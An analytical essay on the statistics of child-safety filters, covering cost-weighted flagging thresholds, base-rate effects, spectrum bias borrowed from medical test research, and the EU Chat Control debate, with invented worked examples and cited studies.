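Suppose, for illustration, that one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The threshold for flagging a request is then a 1 / (1 + 1,000), or about 0.1%, chance that the writer is harmful. The developer should therefore flag a request even if the odds are 500 to 1 that the writer is harmless.

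Low precision alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a filter. If only one flag in 100 is correct, the filter stops 99 harmless people for each abusive request it catches. With the invented figures, those false alarms do 99 units of harm, while the catch prevents 1,000. Someone who objects to the filter has to show that a miss does less harm than these figures assume, or that a false alarm does more.

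The same reasoning partly answers critics who stress how rare abuse is. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that a classifier's best setting depends on prevalence and the harm from errors only through one ratio: the prevalence of one class times the harm from missing it, divided by the same product for the other class. If abusive requests are very rare, making them ten times rarer has almost the same effect on the best setting as making each miss a tenth as harmful. If missing an abusive request does enough harm, that can therefore make up for the rarity of such requests.

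In the rule, p is the actual probability that a request is abusive, and a classifier's score may not match it. A score of 0.001 doesn't necessarily mean that one in 1,000 requests with that score is abusive. To find p, a developer has to check how often such requests turn out to be abusive in the service's own traffic.

Under this rule, defenders of filters who argue that the harm of misses justifies many false alarms usually can't also promise few false alarms at the same threshold. Child Safety in Europe reassures parents that developers tune detection tools to "extremely high precision rates". Thorn, a non-profit that makes such tools, says its image classifier can run at 99% precision. But if a miss were 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, a filter with 99% precision would probably be far too lenient. It would let through many items with a 10% or 20% chance of being abusive, when the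 rule would put the threshold near 0.1%.

### Average and marginal flags

A filter can be worth having and still flag too many requests. The cost rule applies to each request separately, so a developer moving the threshold should consider the precision of the extra flags, not the average precision of all flags.

At its original threshold, the invented filter caught 90% of abusive requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. At the lower threshold, the rates rose to 95% and 1%. Suppose the filter now checks 100 abusive requests and a million harmless ones, and one miss still counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

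| Invented traffic | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests caught | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10,000 | +9,000 |
| Harm prevented, in false alarms | 90,000 | 95,000 | +5,000 |
| Net benefit, in false alarms | 89,000 | 85,000 | −4,000 |

At the lower threshold, about 0.9% of all flags are correct, well above the break-even point of 0.1%, so the filter is still much better than no filter. But only 5 of the 9,005 extra flags are correct, or 0.06%, so lowering the threshold does more harm than good. At that break-even point, lowering it would be worthwhile only if there were fewer than about 5,600 harmless requests for each abusive one.

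A company can't fully justify a strict filter by listing the offenders it has caught, because most of them might have been caught at a higher threshold too. To find out whether lowering the threshold to its current level was worthwhile, reviewers would need to examine a sample of requests that scored just above it.

### What the alarm triggers

Nobody has measured whether a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and no single ratio could suit every filter. A clarifying question takes the father a few seconds to answer, while a report to the police could harm him far more. If a wrongful report were a tenth as bad as a miss, the threshold for reporting would be 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, roughly 90 times the threshold for a refusal in the invented example. A service could therefore reasonably refuse many requests that it should not report.

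Amazon removed the pictures its scan flagged and also reported them to NCMEC. Removing a harmless picture from a training set of billions has almost no effect, so about 250 wrong removals for each confirmed picture may have been worthwhile. Reporting every match was harder to justify, because NCMEC, which looks for abused children, had to deal with more than a million useless reports. Amazon could have kept its low threshold for removals and had people check the matches before reporting them.

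The harm from a miss also varies, and it should include only what a flag would have prevented. If the chatbot would have refused an abusive request anyway, a text classifier that misses it does little damage. If a filter misses a picture of a child who is still being abused, the only chance to find that child may be lost.

Official estimates of the cost of these errors are incomplete. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) compares the costs and benefits of fingerprint matching for British services. It estimates that a system costs £17,000 to £339,000 to build, plus maintenance, technology and moderation. Ofcom found that a reduction in physical abuse alone could outweigh these direct costs for many services. It had no figures for other benefits, such as sparing victims the repeated sharing of their pictures, so it probably understated the value of matching. But its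 costs also leave out harm to people a filter wrongly flags, so the analysis gives no value for C_FA.

For family requests, the case for accepting false alarms is strongest when a false alarm leads to a clarifying question or a brief refusal with advice on where to get help, and weakest when the filter blocks a child who needs protection. If a thirteen-year-old tells a chatbot that her stepfather is abusing her and a filter blocks the message, the outcome table counts one false alarm, with a thousandth of the weight that the invented figures give a miss. But the service has also lost a chance to help an abused child, and misses were given so much weight because of the harm abuse does to children.

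## The case that rarity makes most alarms false

Almost everyone whose messages pass through a child-safety filter is innocent, so critics argue that even a very accurate filter will flag mostly innocent people. The arithmetic is sound, but the share of flagged people who are innocent depends on a real filter's false-alarm rate and on how common abuse is, and companies seldom publish either figure.

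### From the test set to ordinary traffic

The invented text filter had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on its developer's balanced test set, which gave it a precision of 99.9%. Suppose the developer runs it on a million ordinary requests, of which 100 are abusive, and its error rates stay the same. The filter catches 90 of the abusive requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

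The filter hasn't got any worse. The test set contained one harmless request for every abusive one, and ordinary traffic contains 9,999.

To repeat the calculation for any filter, call the prevalence π, the detection rate S and the false-alarm rate F. The share of all requests that are both abusive and flagged is πS, and the share that are harmless but flagged is (1 − π)F. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

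precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given abuse into the probability of abuse given a flag. The table applies the theorem to both thresholds of the invented filter.

| Prevalence (invented filter) | Precision at the original threshold (S = 90%, F = 0.1%) | Precision at the lower threshold (S = 95%, F = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
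| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.1% | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47.4% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.09% |

Lowering the threshold hardly affects precision on the balanced test set, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 it reduces the share of flags that are correct from 1 in 12 to fewer than 1 in 100.

Odds make the rule easier to use. The odds that a flagged request is abusive equal the odds before the flag multiplied by S/F:

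odds after the flag = π / (1 − π) × S / F.

For the invented filter at its original threshold, S/F is 900, so a flag is strong evidence of abuse. But the odds of abuse start at 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 900 raises them only to about 1 to 11.

A developer can also turn the formula round and ask how low the false-alarm rate must be to reach a chosen precision P:

F = S × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P.

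If 1 request in 10,000 is abusive and the filter catches 90% of abusive requests, half its flags will be correct when it flags about 1 harmless request in 11,000. A precision of 90% requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and 99% requires about 1 in 1.1 million. Catching all 100 abusive requests would raise the invented filter's precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 47.4%.

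A filter flags about the same number of innocent parents however rare abusive requests are. If only 10 of the million requests were abusive instead of 100, the filter would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and the father asking about his daughter's rash would be just as likely to be flagged. His risk depends on F and on how closely his question resembles an abusive one. Prevalence affects how much anyone should infer from a flag. The argument from rarity therefore matters most when a flag leads to a ban or a police report, and less when it leads to a refusal, which may be justified even at low precision.

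### From medicine to computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced the problem to computer security engineers with the standard example from medical testing. A disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Axelsson admitted that this had surprised him too. Psychologists use the term "base-rate fallacy" for judging such a result without considering the base rate, which here is 1 in 10,000.

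He then applied the rule to software that detects intrusions. He imagined a small computer network that records a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 harmless entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce precision only from 66% to 58%. But if the software flagged 1 harmless entry in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if it caught every intrusion.

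Axelsson expected people to stop responding to alarms long before that point. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If reviewers of child-safety flags react the same way, false alarms can also cause misses, because a tired reviewer may dismiss the one real case in a long queue.

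When Axelsson compared his target with published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while a few came close. His base rates were subjective, and he cautioned that showing detectors could not meet the target would take as much work as showing that they could.

### The dispute over private messages

The argument has had the most political influence in Europe. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. The dispute over the proposal is about messages and pictures that people send one another, so its figures are not evidence about requests to chatbots.

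The permanent law is still under negotiation. Temporary rules that let services scan voluntarily expired in April 2026, and in July the EU restored them until 3 April 2028, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The member states and the European Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. The European Parliament wants to allow only mandatory searches aimed at suspects, with a judge's permission. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that negotiators plan to finish on 8 December 2026 but remain divided and are discussing a combination of the two approaches.

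In September 2025, more than 500 scientists warned in an open letter that the best detectors would yield "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates" if services used them on hundreds of millions of people, as TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* reported. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed a new letter warning that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose the private information of millions of people to official review, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). That warning depends on the error rate. A rate of a few per cent of all users or messages would be extremely poor for fingerprint matching but is more plausible for classifiers. A study published by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) found that tools for known CSAM were accurate but that those for new material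 and grooming were substantially less so.

heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* retells, with rounded numbers, an example from Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk. In it, Germans send 2 billion WhatsApp messages a day, and 1 in a million is abusive. A filter that catches 99.9% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 1,998 abusive messages and raise almost 2 million false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.1%.

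These sums are correct. But if 1 message in 1,000 were abusive, the filter would make 1,998,000 correct flags and 1,998,000 wrong ones, a precision of 50%, so heise online is wrong to add that a "blatant disproportion" would remain at that rate. The number of false alarms would still be enormous, but the claim that nearly all flags are wrong depends on the assumed prevalence.

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, focuses on the workload that false alarms create. It cites the security researcher Ross Anderson, who argued that a message filter needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. If people in the EU send and receive 10 billion messages a day, even the stricter rate would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. Britain's National Crime Agency, by comparison, needs 200 staff to sort 100,000 alerts a year. This objection would hold even if abuse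 were fairly common, because the number of false alarms depends mainly on how many harmless messages the filter checks.

EDRi also cites figures from the Irish police, who received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020 and marked 852 of them (20%) as child abuse material and 471 (11%) as not. Most of the others were less clear. For example, the police could not determine the person's age in 506 cases and judged 606 to be below the threshold. The share of correct referrals could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if only the 852 count as correct, to 89%, if only the 471 count as errors. The police gave children playing on a beach as an example of the legal content they received, so some of the false alarms were probably ordinary family pictures.

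### What "90% accurate" means

Both sides in the European dispute quote a figure of about 90% for the accuracy of grooming detection, but they apply it to different totals. *Comments of the services of the Commission*, the European Commission's reply to a draft of the parliamentary study, puts the accuracy of Microsoft's tool at 88% before human review. It counts false positives as a share of the messages flagged for review, not of all the messages checked. The 88% is therefore the tool's precision, and 12 of every 100 flagged messages are false alarms. The figure does not show what share of harmless messages the tool flags or what share of grooming it finds.

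EDRi applies a similar figure to every message. It describes an internal document from 2022 in which Commission officials expected 10% false positives and calculated them as 10% of a million correct detections, or 100,000. EDRi calls this an arithmetic error and instead takes 10% of all 10 billion messages, which gives "a billion alarms a day". That would be right if 10% were the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless messages that get flagged. But the Commission's definition implies that 10% of flags are wrong, in which case a million correct detections would come with about 111,000 false alarms.

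Even so, the Commission's figure is a poor forecast, because a filter's precision depends on the material it checks. Suppose Microsoft had measured its 88% on a collection where half the conversations involved grooming. The ratio S/F would be 88/12, or about 7.3, and the same tool would have a precision of about 0.07% on traffic where 1 conversation in 10,000 involved grooming. If Microsoft had instead measured the 88% in live traffic where one message in a million was abusive, the tool would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless message in 7 million, which would be an extraordinary achievement.

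Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these is closer to the truth. According to heise online, providers did not tell the European Commission which data they used to test their systems. EDRi says that the precision rates are industry figures that nobody has independently validated, and that Microsoft has publicly challenged the Commission's use of its number.

The ambiguity is even more serious for new CSAM. Commission officials write that detection tools "can be set to 99.9%" accuracy, "meaning a 0,1% false positive rate". The European Commission (2023) also told the public in an infographic that accuracy "can reach 99.9%". If a 0.1% false positive rate means that 0.1% of flags are wrong, as the Commission's definition implies, there is one false alarm for every 999 correct flags. If it means that the tool flags 0.1% of harmless messages, as in Gigerenzer's example, there are about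 1,000 false alarms for every correct flag, a ratio about a million times higher.

The Commission also points out that staff at a planned EU centre would review reports before police saw them. The odds form shows how much a second check can help. Suppose reviewers look at the invented filter's 1,090 flags and confirm 95% of the abusive requests and 1% of the harmless ones. They would pass on about 86 abusive requests and 10 harmless ones, so precision would rise from 8.3% to about 90%. This assumes that the requests that mislead the filter don't also mislead the reviewers. Precision after review matters most to the police. But review wouldn't prevent the harm that concerns the scientists who object to strangers seeing private messages, because the reviewers would have read about 1,000 harmless requests.

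### How rare is abuse?

Few companies publish how many items they check. Microsoft told the European Commission that it identified about 1 in 370,000 of the items it processed worldwide (0.00027%) as CSAM in both 2023 and 2024. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, found two abusive images among more than 25 million images and videos from the EU in 2023, and one among more than 24 million in 2024.

These shares count only the items that the companies identified. Companies that rely mainly on matching will miss new material, so the true prevalence is probably higher, and nobody knows by how much. Prevalence also varies widely between services. In the random sample of Grok's output, about 1 image in 200 was a sexualised image of a child. With the invented error rates, about 82% of a filter's alarms would be correct on Grok's images, compared with about 0.2% at the rate Microsoft reported. Whether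 most alarms are false therefore depends on the service.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports give no such figure for requests typed to a chatbot. The 1 in 10,000 prevalence in the invented example is an assumption, and the real figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

A service also can't work out the prevalence from the number of flags alone. The invented filter makes about 1,090 flags per million requests. A developer who knows that the false-alarm rate is 0.1% can subtract 1,000 false alarms, divide the remaining 90 flags by the detection rate, and correctly estimate 100 abusive requests. If the developer believes the rate is 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 650, and at 0.109% it gives zero. When abuse is this rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes a large error in the estimated prevalence.

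The base rate also depends on the unit counted. Gigerenzer's example is based on messages, but grooming usually develops over a conversation. If a groomer sends 200 messages and only two look suspicious, prevalence per message is much lower than prevalence per conversation. Axelsson admitted a similar weakness in his calculation, which treated ten log entries as one event mainly for convenience.

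### False-alarm rates that nobody measured

Critics need both a prevalence and a false-alarm rate to make this argument, and they often assume the false-alarm rate. Gigerenzer's example, for instance, uses a rate of 0.1%, which was not measured on any WhatsApp filter.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is far too high an estimate for fingerprint matching. Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as CSAM. At that rate, it would have had 11.7 million false alarms, or about 365 for every item of CSAM. Microsoft did not publish how many flags its reviewers rejected, but Google's reviewers rejected only about 1% of the flags from its own matching tool. For 99% of its flags to be correct at the rate of CSAM that Microsoft reported, a tool can flag at most about 1 in 37 million harmless items.

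Precision can be low even when every fingerprint match is correct. According to EDRi, only 41% of what PhotoDNA flagged at LinkedIn in 2021 was illegal in the EU. EDRi blames this on fingerprint lists that contain legal material. When a service has almost no CSAM, a few entries for legal material can produce most of its flags.

Classifiers have a harder task, yet Yubo's filter seems to have done fairly well. If every flagged case on which its moderators acted was abusive, precision was 80% to 87% in live use, even though abuse is rare. This contradicts the claim that classifiers must produce mostly false alarms. But Yubo did not report how many messages it checked or how much abuse it missed. It may have set a high threshold and let many groomers through, and its moderators may have made mistakes.

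As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong when the false-alarm rate is higher than the prevalence multiplied by the detection rate. Matching usually has a false-alarm rate below that threshold, but classifiers may or may not. The false-alarm rate that the developer measures on test data is not enough to settle the question, because it may not hold in use.

### Checking only suspicious accounts

Doctors deal with rare diseases partly by testing fewer people. As heise online notes, they invite people over 50 for bowel and breast cancer screening because these cancers are more common in that age group, so a positive result is more likely to be right. The European Parliament's proposal to search only suspects' messages would have the same effect.

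*Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes a study by prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, who tested classifiers on material that police had seized from suspects. The researchers had deliberately tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible, and the false-positive rates were 5% to 7%. Suppose such a classifier flags 6% of harmless pictures and catches 90% of abusive ones, and that 1 picture in 10 on a seized device is abusive. Its precision would be about 63%. On the invented chatbot's traffic, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.15%.

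To see what a service gains and loses by checking fewer people, suppose the invented filter checks only accounts already under suspicion. These accounts send 10,000 of the million requests, including half of the abusive ones.

| Invented traffic | Everyone checked | Only suspicious accounts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive requests among them | 100 | 50 |
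| Abusive requests caught | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 82% |
| Abusive requests missed in all | 10 | 55 |

Precision rises tenfold and almost all the false alarms disappear, but the service now misses more than half of the abusive requests. Checking everyone would catch 45 more of them and raise about 990 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra catch. Checking everyone is still better if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, as in the earlier example, but checking only suspects is better if a flag triggers a police report and a miss is only as bad as 10 wrongful reports.

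Some opponents of general scanning would object to it even if the filter never made a mistake. Reuter quotes Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, as saying that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become compatible with the rule of law just because it is voluntary for companies.

The benefit of targeting also depends on how the service chooses its suspects. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, which might be reasonable if suspicion came from an independent source, such as a police investigation. If the service instead selected accounts that often mention children's bodies, it would include paediatric nurses and parents of sick toddlers, whose harmless requests are the most likely to trigger false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 2% in this group, the filter would raise about 200 false alarms instead of 10, and precision would fall from 82% to 18%.

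Even a correct flag can cast suspicion on the wrong person. Wilde reports that in 2024 prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had taken over the suspects' social media accounts and posted the abuse material that the filters detected.

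## The case that laboratory accuracy does not carry over to real use

The base-rate calculations assumed that the hypothetical filter would make errors at the same rates in ordinary traffic as in its developer's test. Medical testing gives good reason to doubt this, because a diagnostic test that rarely gives wrong results for healthy volunteers may give many for the people who come to a clinic. Similarly, a filter that allows requests about recipes and spreadsheets may still block parents' questions about nappy rash.

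### Why promising medical tests failed

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after promising results in early studies. They found two main faults in those studies: some compared too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and some did not keep the test result separate from the final diagnosis.

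One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumours can release. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* reports that more than 95% of 1,020 people attending prevention clinics had less than 5 nanograms per millilitre, so a test with that cut-off would wrongly flag fewer than 5% of them. But smokers and people with inflammatory conditions have raised levels more often, and the test misses many early cancers. It would look accurate in a study that compared people with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers, but a doctor may need to tell early cancer from an inflamed bowel, which is much harder.

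Researchers call it spectrum bias when measured accuracy is wrong because the test cases differ from those in real use, for example by being easier or harder.

Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, showed that a test's accuracy could vary widely among patients at the same place. They studied a urine dipstick for urinary tract infections in 366 consecutive adults at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, clinicians noted each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Technicians who didn't know these estimates then ran the dipstick test and grew a bacterial culture, which determined whether the patient counted as infected.

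The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, but only 56% among the other 259. The 56% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 79%, but that whole range is below the interval for the first group, which starts at 82%. A doctor who knew only the 92% figure would put too much trust in a negative result from a patient with few symptoms.

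Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how such differences arise. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, is diagnosed at a chosen level of blood glucose. A small measurement error often changes the diagnosis for someone close to the cut-off but rarely for someone far from it, so the error rate depends on how many of the people tested are close to it.

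In a simulation of two populations, 20% of people in each had a disease. In one population, most people's values formed a single continuous range, and the test missed 15% of the sick and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy. In the other, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, as they might if researchers recruited patients from a hospital and controls from the community. There the test missed only 2% of the sick and wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy.

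A text filter's scores probably behave similarly. A request for a pancake recipe scores close to zero, so a small error would not push it over the threshold. The father's question about his daughter's rash scores much closer to the threshold.

### How large the error is in medicine

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured the effect across 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They summarised each result as a diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a flag among sick people with the odds of a flag among healthy ones. In terms of the detection rate S and the false-alarm rate F, it is

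diagnostic odds ratio = [S / (1 − S)] / [F / (1 − F)].

Studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group had ratios 3.0 times as high, on average, as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Studies that didn't describe the people tested also overstated accuracy by a factor of 1.4.

The hypothetical developer's test, with 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless requests, resembles the design that Lijmer and colleagues found most misleading. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, treat equal numbers of sick and healthy people as a sign that researchers recruited them separately. Suppose the developer's test exaggerated the odds ratio threefold, and all the error was in the false-alarm rate. The true rate would be about 0.3% instead of 0.1%, and precision at a prevalence of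 1 in 10,000 would fall from 8.3% to 2.9%. The factor of three is an average over medical tests, though, and the exaggeration could be smaller or larger for filters.

Accuracy also varies among studies that recruit patients in more natural ways. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies, none of which recruited controls separately. They ranked the studies in each meta-analysis by how common the disease was. The odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies where the disease was most common as in the quarter where it was rarest, but the odds of clearing a healthy person were only 0.47 times as high. An earlier, smaller analysis that they cite found that accuracy changed by up to 40 percentage points.

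Adding sick people to a sample can't by itself change how a test classifies the healthy ones. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is partly a proxy for spectrum, the mix of patients being tested. The disease is more common among patients at a specialist clinic than among those at a family doctor's office, and the clinic's patients who don't have it often have similar symptoms. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews in the analysis had discussed such effects.

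This evidence only partly favours critics of filters. If a test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people where a disease is common, an odds ratio of 0.47 implies that it wrongly flags only about 5% where the disease is rare. A filter's false-alarm rate could also be lower in ordinary traffic than in the developer's test, depending on which harmless requests the developer tested.

### Rarity and spectrum are separate problems

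Usher-Smith and colleagues use a hypothetical family doctor to separate the two problems. The doctor wants a test that shows which patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection. One study has tried such a test on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detected 97% of the infections and wrongly flagged 3% of the controls, so about 96% of its positive results were correct.

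Only 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection. Putting that prevalence into the formula lowers precision from 96% to 78%. But a study of the general population found that the test detected only 72% of infections and wrongly flagged 8% of people without one. With those rates, precision is 50%. Correcting only for prevalence would leave the doctor far too confident, because a bacterial infection is harder to tell from an ordinary cold than from a bad knee.

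A change in prevalence alters a filter's precision even when its detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed, whereas a change in spectrum, the mix of cases the filter sees, alters the rates themselves. Either can happen without the other. For example, if abuse were as common on a service as in the developer's test set, but many more of the harmless requests were questions about children's bodies, the filter would raise more false alarms and its precision would fall.

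### A mixture of harmless requests

A filter has no single false-alarm rate that holds everywhere, because some harmless requests are more likely to be flagged than others. Suppose harmless requests come in several kinds. Let w_k be the share of all harmless requests that belong to kind k, and F_k the false-alarm rate for that kind. The overall rate is the weighted average

F = Σ w_k F_k.

Suppose 900,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests in the invented traffic are plainly harmless, such as questions about recipes and spreadsheets, and the filter flags 0.1% of them. The other 99,900 are family requests about children's bodies or care, and the filter flags 5% of those.

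| Invented traffic | Harmless requests | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless requests | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 |
| Family requests about bodies or care | 99,900 | 5% | 4,995 |
| All harmless requests | 999,900 | 0.59% | 5,895 |

The filter still catches 90 of the 100 abusive requests, but its precision has fallen from 8.3% to 1.5% (90 / 5,985), even though abuse is no rarer. The developer had tested the filter only on plainly harmless requests and assumed that the 0.1% false-alarm rate would apply to all harmless requests.

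The overall false alarm rate of 0.59% is a poor guide to what individual users experience, because family requests make up 10% of the traffic but 85% of the false alarms. If errors are independent, a user who asks 20 plainly harmless questions has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, while a mother who asks 20 questions about a sick toddler has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Under the earlier assumptions, the break-even precision was 0.1% for refusing a request and about 9% for reporting one to the police. At a precision of 1.5%, the invented filter is still worth using for refusals. At 8.3%, the developer might have thought that reporting every flag was nearly justified, but it clearly isn't at 1.5%.

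The same filter would also perform differently on other services, even if prevalence stayed at 1 in 10,000. If 1% of harmless requests to a programming assistant were family requests, the filter's overall false-alarm rate would be about 0.15% and its precision 5.7%. On a parenting app where the share was 80%, the false-alarm rate would be about 4% and precision 0.2%.

By the same formula, reducing false alarms on family requests would help most. Cutting the false alarm rate for those requests from 5% to 1% would raise precision in the original traffic from 1.5% to 4.5%. Eliminating every false alarm on plainly harmless requests would raise it only to 1.8%.

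### Test sets that are too hard

A developer who knows about this problem might test the filter only on hard negatives, meaning harmless requests that resemble abusive ones, but this creates the opposite error. The table shows what the developer would predict for the invented traffic from each of three test sets, all with 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Harmless requests in the invented test set | False-alarm rate measured | Precision on the test set | False alarms predicted per million requests | Precision predicted in traffic |
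|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless only | 0.1% | 99.9% | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Same mixture as the traffic | 0.59% | 99.3% | 5,895 | 1.5% |
| Family requests only | 5% | 94.7% | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The test on family requests alone predicts more than eight times as many false alarms as the filter would actually raise. Precision barely reflects these differences, since it is above 94% on all three test sets.

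Newman and Kohn (2020) write in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* that a study of the "wellest of the well" makes false alarms look too rare, while including too many of the "sickest of the well" makes them look too common.

Leaving out doubtful cases can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Newman and Kohn compare studies of emergency doctors who used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. In two studies with 146 patients in total, the doctors found every clot and wrongly flagged 5% of patients without one. Both studies recruited patients when it was convenient and may have dropped unclear scans. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required its doctors to decide every case. They found only 70% of the clots and wrongly flagged 11% of patients without one.

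A developer can make the same mistake by dropping requests that expert labelers disagree about, because those are the requests a filter is likely to get wrong.

### The same filters at 1% and 33%

Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, ran the same image filters on a very easy set of harmless pictures and a hard one. KidsNanny is a commercial filter meant to keep unsuitable pictures away from children. Its first stage examines the picture, and its second reads any text in the picture and passes it, with a list of detected objects, to a language model for a final verdict. The test concerned sexual images in general and used no CSAM, so the results are evidence about image filters but not about CSAM detection or chat requests.

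The main test used 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of *UnsafeBench* (2024), of which 683 were labelled unsafe and 371 safe. *UnsafeBench* gathered its pictures by searching two large collections for unsafe ones, and people then labelled the results. Many of the safe pictures are therefore likely to resemble unsafe ones.

KidsNanny's first stage wrongly flagged 133 of the 371 safe pictures (36%), and the two stages together wrongly flagged 123 (33%). Panchal and colleagues don't list false alarms for competing models, but each model's count can be calculated from its precision and detection rate.

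| Image filter | Unsafe pictures detected | Safe pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | 41% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76% | 21% |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 25% |
| Adam-ViT | 68% | 29% |
| KidsNanny, both stages | 89% | 33% |
| KidsNanny, first stage only | 89% | 36% |
| NudeNet | 78% | 51% |

The table leaves out Google's ShieldGemma-2 because its published figures contradict each other. Its overall detection rate implies that it missed 44 unsafe pictures, but its detection rate on pictures containing text implies that it missed 93 in that group alone.

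Panchal and colleagues also ran the filters on 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection designed to exclude people. Every filter wrongly flagged about 1% of them (about 99% specificity). NudeNet, which wrongly flagged half the safe pictures in the main test, did about as well here as FalconsAI.

A 1% false-alarm rate on pictures without people is almost no use for estimating the rate on family photographs, which might show a toddler in the bath, a school swimming lesson or a mother breastfeeding. The 33% figure from *UnsafeBench* can't be applied to family photographs either, because nobody chose its pictures to represent what families upload.

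KidsNanny's precision depends heavily on which of these two rates is used. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pictures on a children's app is sexual, and KidsNanny catches 89% of the sexual ones. Its precision would be about 8% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 0.3% with a rate of 33%. The true figure is probably in between, but the paper gives no way to tell where.

KidsNanny's published precision of 83% does not indicate its precision in real use, because 65% of the pictures in the main test were unsafe. A filter that flagged every picture in that test would have had a precision of 65%. Kohn and colleagues criticise a study of spinal abscesses for the same practice. That study also reported a precision of 83%, but its researchers had chosen two controls for every patient with an abscess, so the figure holds only where a third of patients have one. Panchal and colleagues nevertheless use 75% precision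 on their test set as one boundary of a "deployment-viable zone".

The developers tested their own product and acknowledge the conflict of interest. But this conflict can't explain the gap between the two sets of pictures, because other developers' filters show the same gap.

### Hate speech in real posts

The closest evidence on text comes from hate speech filters. *NaijaHate* (2024) tested them on a representative sample of Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful, compared with 31% of the posts in typical English test sets. The filters' average precision, a score that averages precision over thresholds from strict to lenient, was 34%, far below what tests on the usual datasets had suggested. *NaijaHate* names the rarity of hate speech as a possible cause, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from spectrum.

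*HateDay* (2024), which uses posts representative of a day on Twitter, offers better evidence for spectrum effects. The filters did much worse on these posts than on academic datasets or functional tests, which are examples written to check particular abilities. They did better where the academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attack online. Political hatred, for example, was common in real posts but underrepresented in the datasets. Performance was not similarly related to the amount of resources for building filters.

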